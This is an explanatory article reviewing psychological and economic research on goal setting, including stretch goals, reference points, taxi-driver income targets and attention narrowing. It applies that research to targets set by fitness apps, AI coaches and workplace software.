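# When AI systems set goals for people, and what goal-setting research warns

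## What is a goal in this research, and how do AI systems come to set one?

Software now sets some of people's goals at work and in daily life. The Google Health app, called Fitbit until May 2026, gives users a weekly cardio target. It scores how hard the wearer's heart has worked, adds up the scores for the week, and shows the total as a ring that closes as the wearer nears the target. Google typically bases the target on the wearer's average score over the previous four weeks. New users get a target after wearing the device for a week or two, without a trainer's involvement.

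Psychologists, and later economists, have studied for decades how such numbers affect people. Specific, difficult goals often raise performance, but they can also narrow attention, encourage cheating and weaken motivation. Nearly all of this research concerns goals set by an experimenter, a boss or the person who had to reach them. Researchers have only recently begun to test directly how much of it holds when software sets the goal, so a good deal of what anyone can say about AI-set goals is inferred from research on goals that people set.

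### Goals, targets and quotas

A goal is a result that a person is trying to reach. *Goal Setting and Task Performance* (Locke, Shaw and colleagues, 1980), a research review for the US Office of Naval Research, distinguishes it from the task, which is the work to be done. If two people each spend half an hour on simple addition, but one has to finish many problems and the other only a few, they have the same task but different goals.

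A target is a goal stated as a number or standard, with or without a reward or penalty, and a quota is a target that a worker must meet. "Walk more" is a goal. The 10,000 steps a day that Google's devices start with is a target. Three hundred parcels an hour, with a warning for anyone who falls short, would be a quota. A person can ignore a number, however. In *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for the Australian professional body in exercise science, Swann, Buchan and colleagues (2026) say that even an intention is not a goal until the person is ready to put effort into it.

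Experiments usually vary how specific and how difficult a goal is. The usual comparison is a do-your-best goal, an instruction to try hard without a stated level of performance. A stretch goal, at the other extreme, seems impossible or nearly impossible with present abilities and methods.

Researchers also distinguish a performance goal, which is to reach a level of output, from a learning goal, which is to find or master ways of doing the task. A runner's performance goal might be to run 10 km in under 50 minutes, and their learning goal might be to find and try one new way to improve their pace. Another branch of psychology uses "performance goal" to mean the wish to look better than other people. Goals also differ in who chooses them. A goal is assigned if someone else chooses it for the person pursuing it, participative if they choose it together, and self-set if the person chooses it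 alone.

### From Locke's experiments to SMART

Locke and colleagues trace the research to academic psychology and to industry. The academic work began with the Würzburg School, a group of early twentieth-century German psychologists who studied how a task held in mind steers thought. In industry, Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of 1911 gave workers measured amounts of work, and in the 1950s Peter Drucker described management by objectives, in which managers and their staff agree on specific objectives and later compare results against them. Managers were therefore using goals well before psychologists could tell them much about whether goals worked.

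Edwin Locke, an American psychologist, began to test the idea in the laboratory in the 1960s. His 1966 paper with J. F. Bryan compared the effects of setting goals, learning rules and knowing one's score. In two other early experiments, Locke and Kendall gave people scrambled words and let them choose how long a word to work on. People with harder goals and plans tended to pick harder words, whether the experimenters had varied the goals or the participants had chosen their own. Incentives changed the choices to the extent that they changed the goals. That result became a central claim of the theory, which holds that money, feedback and similar influences affect behaviour largely by changing what a person is trying to do.

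In the 1970s, Gary Latham, a psychologist who studied people at work, joined Locke and others in testing the idea outside the laboratory, on logging crews and typists. By 1980, Locke, Latham and their co-authors could report that goals had a positive or partly positive effect in 90% of the studies they reviewed.

SMART is a checklist for wording goals, which George Doran proposed in a management article in 1981. The usual version today asks for goals that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, but Doran used "assignable" for the A and "realistic" for the R. Swann and colleagues point out that his article cited no theory or evidence, and that publications on physical activity alone have used 34 different terms for the letters. The checklist also fits poorly with goal-setting theory, which recommends challenging goals, whereas SMART asks for achievable ones. Doran never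 meant every objective to meet all five criteria. The criteria can help someone word a goal clearly, but they don't establish whether anyone will pursue it.

A count of positive studies leaves open how much better people did. For that, researchers use effect size d: the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose walkers with a target average 8,500 steps a day, walkers told to do their best average 8,000, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1,000. Then

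d = (8,500 − 8,000) / 1,000 = 0.5

If step counts follow a bell curve, the average walker with a target takes more steps than about 69% of the do-your-best group. If individuals varied more, with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, the same 500 extra steps would give a d of only 0.25.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Swann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) with a d of 0.55 for the effect of goal setting on physical activity. Whether a large d means a large benefit depends on what the researchers measured. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) compared goals that a language model wrote for people with goals that people wrote for themselves, and found a d of 2.26 in the model's favour. But the study scored how well the goals met the SMART criteria, not whether people acted on them.

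### How a goal is supposed to work

According to the theory, a goal changes performance in four ways. It directs attention, so someone chasing a cardio target focuses on the activities that count towards it and may skip stretching, which barely counts. It raises effort to match the level asked for, so a person with many sums to finish in half an hour works faster than a person with few. It makes people persist, which is why a walker with 9,000 steps at ten in the evening goes round the block again. When trying harder is not enough, it prompts people to look for a better strategy, such as getting off the bus a stop early.

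That search can also lead someone to shake the tracker until it counts steps. Researchers call this gaming, which means raising the measured number without producing what it was meant to measure.

Economists describe the pull of a goal somewhat differently. *Goal setting and worker motivation*, an overview of the research for employers and policymakers, explains that in their models a goal serves as a reference point, the level against which a person counts a result as a gain or a loss. People feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose a walker has a target of 10,000 steps, and each step short of it causes two units of dissatisfaction while each step beyond it brings one unit of pleasure. Going from 9,000 steps to 10,000 then removes 2,000 units of dissatisfaction, while going from 10,000 to 11,000 adds only 1,000 units of pleasure. The walker therefore has a strong reason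 to reach the target and a much weaker one to continue past it. This fits the psychologists' account and adds a reason why an easy target can be counterproductive, since people relax once they reach it.

The theory's first condition is goal commitment, which is how determined a person is to reach a goal and how unwilling to drop it. Locke and colleagues write of goals set by someone else that "an assigned goal which is rejected can hardly regulate performance."

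The person also needs the ability to do the task, and the task must be simple enough for extra effort to improve performance. For a beginner at something complicated, Swann and colleagues advise against a hard performance goal and suggest a learning goal or an open one, such as "see how many steps you can reach today". They consider starting to exercise complicated because the person has to work out what to do, how hard, how often and when. If they are right, a step target suits people who are already active better than the inactive people whom developers of health apps most hope to reach.

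Feedback matters too. In three of the laboratory experiments that Locke and colleagues reviewed, on energy saving, clerical work and computation, high goals beat low ones only among people who could see how they were doing. Finally, a person's goals should not conflict, since reaching one may then mean giving up another. (In 1980 the reviewers noted that researchers had paid little attention to this.)

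An app with a progress ring can give feedback better than most managers could, but it has more difficulty meeting the other conditions. For example, four weeks of heart-rate data don't show whether the wearer cares about the target, or has a newborn at home and a competing goal of getting some sleep.

### Drafting, calculating, enforcing

"AI sets the goal" can mean at least three different things, and they differ mainly in what happens if the person says no.

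In the mildest case, an AI system drafts a goal that the person can reject. The Google Health Coach, a paid feature built on the company's Gemini models, starts with a conversation about the user's aims, routine, equipment and injuries. It then helps the user set weekly targets and a plan, according to Google's description when the coach left preview in May 2026. The user can change the plan by talking to the coach, or abandon it. Chi and colleagues name other products that make plans or word goals for their users, including the productivity tools Notion AI and Motion and the coaching services BetterUp and Rocky.ai.

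Language models are well suited to drafting goals because they can give a vague wish a number and a deadline. The worry is that people may lack psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal is their own. Chi and colleagues compare a goal with an email: an email has mostly done its job once it is sent, whereas a goal is worth little unless the person acts on it. Even a user who is free to reject a drafted goal may accept it politely and then forget it.

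Software can also calculate an adaptive target, one that it updates from a person's recent behaviour, as Google's does with the weekly cardio target. A user who scores 90, 110, 120 and 80 over four weeks has an average of 100. If the user scores 140 the next week, the 90 drops out and the average rises to 112.5. Google does not publish the full formula, but any target that follows such an average will tend to rise after a good week.

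When good performance now raises the later target, people can have a reason to hold back, which is known as a ratchet effect. The stakes are low in a fitness app, because users can edit the goal and don't lose pay for missing it.

Averaging four numbers doesn't require artificial intelligence. For paying subscribers, the AI coach sets the target instead, based on whether the user's current focus is to recover, maintain or build fitness. That choice matters more than the arithmetic, because the same four weeks of data could justify a lower target, the same one or a higher one.

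The third possibility is that software enforces a target through pay or discipline. This is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate or discipline work, which has spread well beyond the warehouses and delivery platforms where it became known. In a 2018 letter, which The Verge published the following year, a lawyer for Amazon described a warehouse system that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations automatically. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. Unlike a Google Health user, a warehouse worker who ignored the target might lose their job.

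An employer decides to judge work by items per hour and to attach consequences to a shortfall. The software, which has no aims of its own, sets the number or applies it. Employers can also change the aim. In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) put the outcome of the work ahead of the choice of tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported the change as a warning against running up AI use in the belief that more of it means better work. Managers could make this change without altering an algorithm, and they still decide what they want from engineers, however much of the measuring they hand over.

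*The Competence Paradox (2025)* argues that algorithmic dashboards promise better performance but often erode autonomy and trust, and that goal-setting theory cannot explain this contradiction. That last claim seems too strong. The theory holds that a goal's effect depends on people's commitment to it, which offers at least a starting point for explaining what happens when workers resent a numerical target. But Locke and colleagues also listed a supportive manager among the conditions that help goals work, and the experiments behind that list did not test software in the manager's role.

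## When do specific and difficult goals improve performance, and when do they stop?

By 1990, Locke and Latham had nearly 400 studies of goal setting to review, most of them about the benefits of specific, challenging goals. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, with careful doses and a warning label, but it accepts that such goals have raised performance in hundreds of experiments on four continents. Supporters and critics disagree about how large the gain is, which tasks it holds for, and how hard a goal can get before it stops helping.

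### How much a goal adds

Five meta-analyses published between 1984 and 2011 compared specific goals with do-your-best goals or no goal, and found effect sizes (d) between 0.42 and 0.56. In *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) found a smaller effect of 0.34 across 384 comparisons and 16,523 people. They counted only randomised experiments in which the goal was the one difference between the groups, and they included unpublished theses because journals tend to favour positive results. Where researchers had reported only that a result was not significant, they entered the effect as zero. An effect of 0.34 means that the average person with a goal did better than about 63% of the comparison group, most of whom had a do-your-best goal.

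Those zeros probably make the estimate too low, because a nonsignificant result can still be positive. Without them, d rises to 0.40. There were also signs of publication bias, which would inflate the estimate, but the larger experiments alone gave 0.38, so the result doesn't seem to depend on small studies with inflated effects. A d between 0.3 and 0.4 seems about right for the kind of experiment psychologists usually run.

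Two-thirds of the comparisons in these experiments used university students, and about half involved mental tasks, such as solving a maze. On average, researchers took their last measurement two weeks after setting the goal. Goals worked better for the general public than for students, which is encouraging for designers of health apps. But an app keeps setting targets for months, and two weeks of data can't show whether they still motivate people after that long.

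The effect also depended on what the researchers measured. It was d = 0.37 for the outcome that the goal named and 0.18 for a related outcome, such as the weight of people whose goal was to resist certain foods. A step target may therefore do more for a person's step count than for their health. Goals that people received online or from a computer (20 comparisons) worked less well than goals set face to face, but Epton and colleagues ended their search in November 2015, long before chatbots could discuss goals with people.

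*The effectiveness of multi component goal setting interventions*, a meta-analysis of 52 programmes with 5,912 participants, reports the larger figure for physical activity, a d of 0.55. The programmes included more than goal setting, so the effect can't be attributed to goals alone. Epton and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the goal and found 0.44 for health and 0.41 for sport.

Difficult goals had an effect of d = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for both easy and moderate goals, as Locke and Latham's theory predicts. But most of the difficult goals were achievable. Only ten comparisons involved goals that people would probably miss, too few to analyse. The usual advice to aim high therefore rests mainly on evidence from achievable goals, and it can't be assumed to hold for goals that are out of reach.

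Some of the theory's other conditions found little support. In 25 comparisons, people who got a goal and feedback did no better than people who got neither (d = 0.01), although the numbers were small and earlier meta-analyses had found that feedback helped. Goals also worked less well in experiments that asked people, before the task, how committed they were. Epton and colleagues suspect that the question makes some people notice that they aren't committed. If so, an app that asks users to rate their determination could make their goals less effective.

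### Complex and unfamiliar tasks

A goal makes people try harder, which helps only if they have some idea what to do. In 1989 Christopher Earley, Terry Connolly and Göran Ekegren asked people to predict share prices from several pieces of information about each company, a task for which most had no good method. People with specific, difficult goals tried more strategies but predicted worse than people told to do their best. There were many plausible ways to combine the information, and it was hard to tell a good one from a lucky one. The pressure of the goal seems to have kept people switching strategies when they would have learned more by sticking with one.

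Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman published a related result the same year. They had about a thousand US Air Force trainees learn a simulated air traffic control task, landing planes on different runways under rules about wind, weather and type of aircraft. Performance goals hurt performance when trainees received them early in practice, but could help once the rules were more familiar. Kanfer and Ackerman attributed this to limited attention. Beginners need all their attention to work out the rules, and a goal diverts some of it to checking how far behind they are, while people who have learned the task have attention to spare.

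Researchers then asked whether a different kind of goal would help a beginner. In 1996, Dawn Winters and Gary Latham had students make up class schedules. On a simple version of the task, a target for the number of schedules worked best. On a complicated version, students did best with a learning goal, which was to discover a certain number of ways to do the task. In 2004, Gerard Seijts, Latham and colleagues used a business simulation based on the mobile phone industry. Players whose goal was to find and use several strategies for gaining market share ended up with a larger share than players whose goal was to reach a particular share.

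The players who did best on market share had no target for it. A goal like "find six ways to win customers" gives a beginner something to do next, which a market share target doesn't. Similarly, *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, a review of 27 studies, reports the largest effect for process goals, which concern how to carry out a movement or a plan (d = 1.36). An effect that large from so few studies deserves some suspicion, but its direction is consistent with the market share result.

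The evidence conflicts on whether goals help less when tasks are more complex. An influential 1987 meta-analysis by Robert Wood and colleagues found that they do, but Epton and colleagues found no such pattern in the 225 comparisons where they could rate task complexity. Complexity may be the wrong thing to rate, which could explain the conflict. In the air traffic task, the rules stayed the same from the first day to the last, while the trainees gained experience. A rating based only on the task doesn't capture that change, and software that gives novices and experts the same kind of target doesn't account for it.

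Exercise researchers have also tested the open goals that Swann and colleagues recommend for beginners. In a 2020 experiment by Rebecca Hawkins, Swann and others, adults took a six-minute walking test with different goals. Active participants walked furthest with a specific goal, while insufficiently active participants walked furthest with an open one. This is promising, but such a short test can't show whether open goals help people form a habit. Specific goals have also raised activity among insufficiently active adults in programmes lasting between three weeks and about half a year, so the case against specific goals for beginners is weaker in exercise than in air traffic control.

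### The goal as a reference point

Psychologists explain these results through attention and strategy. Economists treat a goal as the line between gains and losses, which better explains why a goal can be too high. Their account goes back to *Goals as reference points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999), which borrowed the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In one of the paper's examples, which Collins uses for teaching in *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. If they set different goals one day and then do the same number, one can be pleased and the other disappointed.

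A small model shows how this affects effort. Suppose each unit of effort produces one unit of output, and total effort *e* puts a burden of *e*²/12 on the worker. The added burden of a little more effort is then *e*/6 per unit, which rises as the worker tires, from 1 at an effort of 6 to 2 at an effort of 12. Without a goal, each unit of output is worth 1 to the worker, who therefore stops at 6.

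With a goal, each unit below it is worth 2 to the worker, because it reduces a loss, and each unit above it is still worth 1. If the goal is 10, the worker continues past 6, because even the tenth unit takes less than 2 in effort. An eleventh would take more than 1 in effort and be worth only 1, so the worker stops at 10. If the goal is 20, every unit within reach is worth 2, and the worker stops at 12, when one more unit would take that much effort.

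| Goal | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | |
| 5 | 6 | 1 above the goal |
| 10 | 10 | Goal met |
| 12 | 12 | Goal met |
| 20 | 12 | 8 below the goal |

An easy goal changes nothing here, and the worker exactly meets any goal between 6 and 12. Raising the goal from 12 to 20 adds no output, but it leaves the worker eight units short, with 16 units of dissatisfaction. A manager who looked only at output would miss the dissatisfaction.

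Corgnet, Gómez-Miñambres and Hernán-Gonzalez (2016), in *Goal Setting in the Principal-Agent Model*, developed a fuller version and tested it in a laboratory, with participants playing bosses and workers. When bosses could set goals that had no effect on pay, workers produced 28.1% more, even though they received a smaller share of the output (40.4% rather than 45.1%). Bosses raised fixed pay slightly, from 98.7 to 104.9 cents, as the model predicts, because a worker who expects to miss the goal sometimes wants compensation for accepting it. Bosses still earned 17.3% more. In the model, the most profitable goal for the boss is always one that an able worker can reach.

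People do behave outside the laboratory as though reaching a number matters. In *Round Numbers as Goals*, professional baseball players near the end of a season try to finish with a batting average just above .300 rather than just below it, and high-school students are more likely to retake the SAT, the US college entrance test, after scoring just short of a round number. *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a study of marathon runners, reports a similar pattern in finishing times, which bunch just under round numbers such as four hours. (People just short of a goal also have the strongest reason to misreport.)

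An experiment summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago fits the model less neatly. People counted the 1s in tables of 0s and 1s, and those who set a goal completed 6.5% more tables than those who didn't. The experimenters encouraged some of the people with goals to make them easier or harder. These people changed their goals by about 25%, but for a given level of expectation, the difficulty of the goal made little difference to how much they completed. The practice round had a clearer effect, as people who had practised on easy tables, and so expected to do well, completed 17% more than people who had practised on hard ones. Having a goal seems to have made the whole task feel more worthwhile, whereas in the model the extra motivation should disappear once a person reaches the goal. Some participants pushed on to reach their goal and some eased off afterwards,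 but only when they were close to it.

The library experiment in *Goal setting and worker motivation* poses a different problem for the model above, in which an easy goal does no harm and a very hard one works as well as a merely hard one. Temporary workers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, had to find and reshelve about 35,000 books. A goal raised their output by 15%. Output was highest with a goal of 150 books a shift and lower, by about the same amount, with goals of 100 and 200. Workers with an easy goal produced less than those with no goal. They evidently took an easy goal as a sign of what the library considered enough, and many workers must have given up on the hardest goal.

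Setting a higher goal doesn't always help people raise more money, either. Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm found that among people fundraising for charity, women who set a low goal raised more than women who set none, while those who set a high goal raised no more. They suggest that differences in optimism and grit may explain this, but the model includes neither.

### Why people give up or gamble

Heath and colleagues also attribute giving up to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the further a person is from the goal, the less one more unit matters. If the goal is 20,000 steps, getting from 19,000 to 20,000 feels important, but getting from 2,000 to 3,000 hardly seems worth the effort.

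To put this into the model, replace the flat 2 units of dissatisfaction per missing unit with a curve, say four times the square root of the shortfall. Being 1 unit short then costs the worker 4, being 4 short costs 8, and being 9 short costs 12. Everything else stays the same. With a goal of 12, the worker still does best by reaching it. With a goal of 13, something different happens:

- reaching the goal takes effort of 13, which costs 13²/12, or about 14.1;
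- stopping at 4 leaves a shortfall of 9, which costs 12, plus 4²/12, or about 1.3, for the effort, making 13.3 in all.

Stopping at 4 is better. Raising the goal by one unit cuts output from 12 to 4, which is less than the worker would produce with no goal. If the goal is 20, effort falls to about 3. Real people won't have such a sharp breaking point, and a different curve would put it elsewhere. But the example shows how raising a goal that works well can make it worse than no goal, even though the worker hasn't changed.

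The same curve can make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose someone who plays safe will finish 4 units short of the goal, which is a loss of 8 on the curve. They could instead take a gamble with even odds of reaching the goal or finishing 9 units short. On average, the gamble leaves them 4.5 units short, which is worse than playing safe. But their loss on the curve is either 0 or 12, an average of 6, so they prefer the gamble.

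Richard Larrick, Heath and Wu tested this in 2009 by offering people a choice between a safe option and a risky lottery. Of the people with a do-your-best goal, 37% took the safe option, compared with 11% of those with a demanding goal. In bargaining experiments, people with high goals were less willing to adjust their offers, even when that meant losing a deal that would have benefited both sides. Diminishing sensitivity isn't needed to explain all of this, because if only the lottery pays enough to reach the goal, anyone who cares about the goal will lean towards the lottery. Either way, someone who sets a demanding goal to get better results may get a wider spread of results.

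### Stretch goals

Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* that the success stories business writers often use to recommend stretch goals are flawed evidence, because the writers picked companies that had succeeded. To find out what happens to everyone else, the researchers had people run a simulated airline.

The simulation is based on People Express, an American start-up airline. Players decide how many aircraft to order, how many staff to hire, what to charge, how much to spend on marketing and how much service to offer. Mistakes are easy to make because new staff take time to train, and an airline that adds planes faster than trained staff soon has angry customers and empty seats. Each game covered ten simulated years, and each participant played three games.

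In the first experiment, 134 managers on an executive MBA course played in teams of two or three. Half the teams got a moderate goal of $60 million in total profit, which was the median result when pilot players had a do-your-best goal. The other half got a stretch goal of $315 million, which only the top tenth of pilot players had reached. In the third game, the median team with the moderate goal made more than $110 million, while the median team with the stretch goal made $6 million. A few teams with stretch goals did so well that their group's average was no lower, and with only 39 teams in the analysis, neither the difference in medians nor that in averages was statistically significant. But profits clearly varied more with stretch goals, with a standard deviation of $219 million compared with $113 million for moderate goals.

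A second experiment, with 59 students who played alone, had similar results. The median was higher with the stretch goal this time, at $185 million against $138 million, but the difference could again have been due to chance. The best fifth of the students with stretch goals averaged about $953 million, while the rest averaged about $120 million, so anyone who looked only at the top performers would overestimate how well stretch goals worked. Only 19% of players with stretch goals in the first experiment and 13% in the second reached them or came close.

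In the second experiment, the students with stretch goals also became less committed to them. Before the first game, they were about as committed to their goals as the students with moderate goals were, at 5.4 and 5.8 on a ten-point scale. Before the third, their commitment had fallen to 4.0, while the moderate group's had risen slightly to 6.1. The students with stretch goals were also more willing to take risks, and they made more drastic changes of strategy, much as Earley and colleagues' forecasters had.

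Gary and colleagues describe what happens next with a formula from Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer models of organisations. The goal that a person privately pursues is a mixture of the assigned goal and what they have achieved so far:

private goal = *C* × assigned goal + (1 − *C*) × past performance

Here *C* is commitment, from 0 to 1. If a manager made $50 million last time and is assigned a goal of $315 million, a *C* of 0.9 means the manager privately aims for $288.5 million. If disappointment has lowered *C* to 0.4, the private goal is $156 million. Another poor result lowers both commitment and past performance, so the private goal drops again. By this formula, students with stretch goals were privately aiming 47% below their assigned goals by the third game, compared with 18% for the moderate group. These are estimates, because nobody asked the students for their private goals.

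These experiments have limits. They compared stretch goals with moderate ones, so they don't show whether a stretch goal is better or worse than a do-your-best goal. The stretch goal was also very hard rather than impossible, since one pilot player in ten had reached it. The students earned bonuses for hitting their targets, so those with stretch goals had less chance of earning anything, and some of their lost commitment may have been a sensible response to that. Still, the pattern fits what diminishing sensitivity predicts, and it appeared with managers as well as students.

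Whether a wide spread of results is acceptable depends on who bears the losses. Gary and colleagues note that a venture capital fund, where one Amazon covers the losses from many failures, might reasonably want its companies to have stretch goals, while a family with most of its money in one firm should not. By the same reasoning, stretch goals are a poor choice for one person's exercise plan, because other people's success doesn't make up for that person's failure.

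Sim Sitkin and colleagues argued in 2011, on theoretical grounds, that the organisations most likely to adopt stretch goals are the least able to use them. Struggling companies adopt them because they need a dramatic improvement, but a single failed experiment may put them out of business. Companies that are doing well and have money to spare could survive several failed experiments, but they feel no need for such an improvement.

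### A company that doubled its output

People sometimes meet very ambitious targets. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers with the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that it accepted per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise.

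The stretch target itself may have contributed rather little to this apparent success. Once He and colleagues accounted for which developers were using AI, they found that output rose by only about 10% after the announcement. It rose by about another 12% when each developer started using AI tools, and kept rising as they used them more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users, who had the same target, gained nothing.

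He and colleagues estimate that using AI raised an individual developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once, so they can't say how much of it was due to better AI models, the target, or something else. They treat the target as a catalyst that led developers to use the tools. This fits the theory quite well, because a hard goal is supposed to make people look for a better method, and these developers, unlike the airline managers, had one to find. But there was no comparison company that had the tools without the target, and Gary and colleagues warn about this kind of evidence from a single successful company.

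The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Reversals are a limited guide to quality. Each developer had about 1.4 times as many as before, and the share reversed stayed flat only because total output grew faster. People also checked less of the code, while AI systems took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but these figures would not show slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

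The company was also unusually well placed to meet the target. It put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, and much of its code was new. In its older code, the gain from AI was small and not statistically significant. The same target would be considerably harder for engineers at a company without those advantages.

### When a goal becomes a ceiling

In the small model, a worker with a goal of 10 stops at exactly 10. The best-known evidence that people do this in real work comes from New York taxi drivers. In the 1990s drivers typically rented a cab for a shift and kept their fares, so they could stop when they liked. In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if each had a daily income target and went home on reaching it. Standard economics suggests that they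 should have worked longer on those days. The tendency to stop early was weaker among experienced drivers.

A daily income target can cost a driver money. A driver who wants $200 a day might earn $40 an hour on Monday and $25 an hour on Tuesday. The driver would work five hours on Monday and eight on Tuesday, and make $400. Working six and a half hours each day would bring in $422.50 for the same 13 hours. *Goals and Psychological Accounting* (2011) proposes that people set daily targets anyway because judging results in separate, narrow accounts helps with self-control. A driver with a monthly target can go home early and promise to make up for it later, which is harder to do with a daily target.

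The finding was soon questioned. Camerer and colleagues calculated hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours on the driver's trip sheet. If a sheet overstated the hours, the day would seem both longer and worse paid than it was, and such errors can create the pattern they found even if drivers have no targets. They tried to correct for this by using what other drivers earned on the same day. In 2005, the Princeton economist Henry Farber instead looked at whether drivers stopped working after each trip. The hours they had worked predicted when they stopped, but their earnings did not clearly do so.

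A 2011 reanalysis by Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng partly revived the idea of targets. They assumed that drivers had two targets, one for income and one for hours, both based on what a driver would normally expect for that day. This model fitted Farber's data better than one without targets. In *Why you can't find a taxi in the rain* (2015), Farber used a much larger dataset, electronic records of trips in New York from 2009 to 2013. He found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, and only a minority behaved as though they had an income target.

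An experiment with Zurich bicycle messengers suggests how both sides could be partly right. Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette reported in 2007 that messengers who temporarily received a higher commission signed up for more shifts, as standard economics predicts, but brought in less revenue per shift. A person can respond sensibly to pay when deciding whether to work and still ease off during the day once they feel they have earned enough. Tiredness from the extra shifts could also explain some of the drop, although Fehr and Goette found that the messengers who eased off were those with the strongest dislike of losses.

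In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô went back to the New York records to see whether it mattered when in a shift a driver earned the money. Extra income made a driver more likely to stop if it had come in recently, but made little difference if it had come early in the shift. A fixed daily target can't explain that, because a dollar counts the same towards it at any hour. They suggest that drivers do compare their earnings with a reference point, but one that changes during the day, so by evening a driver has got used to a good morning's earnings and no longer treats them as a reason to go home.

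## What do people overlook while they pursue a target?

The taxi studies are about how long people keep working towards a target, but a target can also affect what they notice. A warehouse worker filling orders at a required rate watches the shelf labels and the clock, and may walk past a puddle that a colleague could slip on.

Goal-setting theory predicts this, since a goal speeds up the order by directing attention to it and away from the puddle. Wright's *Goal Setting and Monetary Incentives* quotes Locke and Latham as writing that people pursue a goal "while ignoring nongoal-relevant activities."

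A worker pursuing a target may not notice a puddle on the floor, or may notice it and keep walking because they don't have the four minutes it would take to mop it up. A reminder could help the worker who didn't notice, but the worker who is short of time needs a lower target. Some people also neglect work on purpose once they learn that nobody counts it, which is closer to gaming the target. Most experiments record only that something went undone, which could mean either that people didn't notice it or that they didn't have time for it.

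### How one goal pushes out another

The most direct evidence about attention comes from laboratory work on goal shielding, the tendency of an active goal to make a person's other goals harder to bring to mind. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies that measured this effect using reaction times. When people were committed to a goal and had it in mind, their other goals came to mind less readily.

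Shielding suppressed other goals more when they served the same larger purpose as the first goal, and less when they helped achieve it. Suppose someone takes up running to get fit. Swimming would also make them fit, so they should forget about it more easily than about buying running shoes. Shielding also helped people reach the goal they were pursuing, so it is hard to call it a defect. But reaction times in a laboratory can't show whether a runner forgets about swimming for a month.

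Attention also seems to narrow once a person stops deciding and starts planning. In three experiments by Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), people did a computer task while irrelevant words appeared on the screen. Those in the mindset of weighing up a decision later recognised more of the words than those in the mindset of planning how to carry one out. If this holds for work and exercise, it is better to ask what a target leaves out before anyone starts pursuing it.

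Critics of goal setting often cite a famous 1999 experiment in which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked through the game. *Goals Gone Wild* says most viewers missed the gorilla, though the usual figure is about half, and treats the result as directly relevant to goal setting.

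Viewers in that experiment were told where to look, but they had no number of passes to reach, and no group had a do-your-best goal for comparison. Those who followed the team in black were more likely to see the gorilla, presumably because the gorilla was dark too. The study shows that people who concentrate on one thing can miss something conspicuous for a few seconds, and applying that finding to a sales target over a financial quarter is an analogy.

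### The brochure experiment

In 1990, Barry Staw and Richard Boettger studied something closer to a work target. They asked students to correct a paragraph that was supposedly going into a brochure promoting their business college. It had grammatical mistakes, and some of its content was plainly wrong or unsuitable for a brochure. Staw and Boettger wanted to know who would fix a badly designed task as well as carry it out.

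In an experiment on correcting a text, students told to do their best were more likely to fix the content than students given a specific goal. Accounts differ on what the specific goal was, which affects what the experiment shows. According to *Goals Gone Wild*, it was to correct either the grammar or the content, and the do-your-best group did better at correcting both. Wright describes it as a certain number of errors to correct. Students told to fix the grammar who left the content alone did what they were asked. But if the goal was only a number, aiming for it may have discouraged students from questioning the text.

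Both accounts give the direction of the difference but not its size, so a manager can't use them to judge how much to worry. The students with specific goals may also have seen the bad content and decided that fixing it wasn't their job. Staw and Boettger wrote that goals "inform the individual about what behavior is valued and appropriate," which is an explanation based on obedience as much as attention. Researchers could repeat the experiment and ask students afterwards which errors they had noticed, to separate those who missed the bad content from those who left it alone.

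### Quantity against quality

A target can also lead people to do the task itself less well. In 1978 Janet Bavelas and Eric Lee ran four laboratory studies in which people had to reach a certain quantity on tasks such as adding numbers, estimating sums and thinking of uses for words. People given harder goals produced more, but the quality was lower. Interviews after the addition task suggested that some people had redefined the task, seemingly because they took the number as a hint about how careful to be, much as the library workers took an easy goal as a sign of how much was enough.

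This is a reasonable way to interpret an instruction. If a teacher asks for fifty ideas in ten minutes, nobody expects fifty good ones. Bavelas and Lee set no goal for quality and gave no feedback on it, so participants had little reason to think it mattered.

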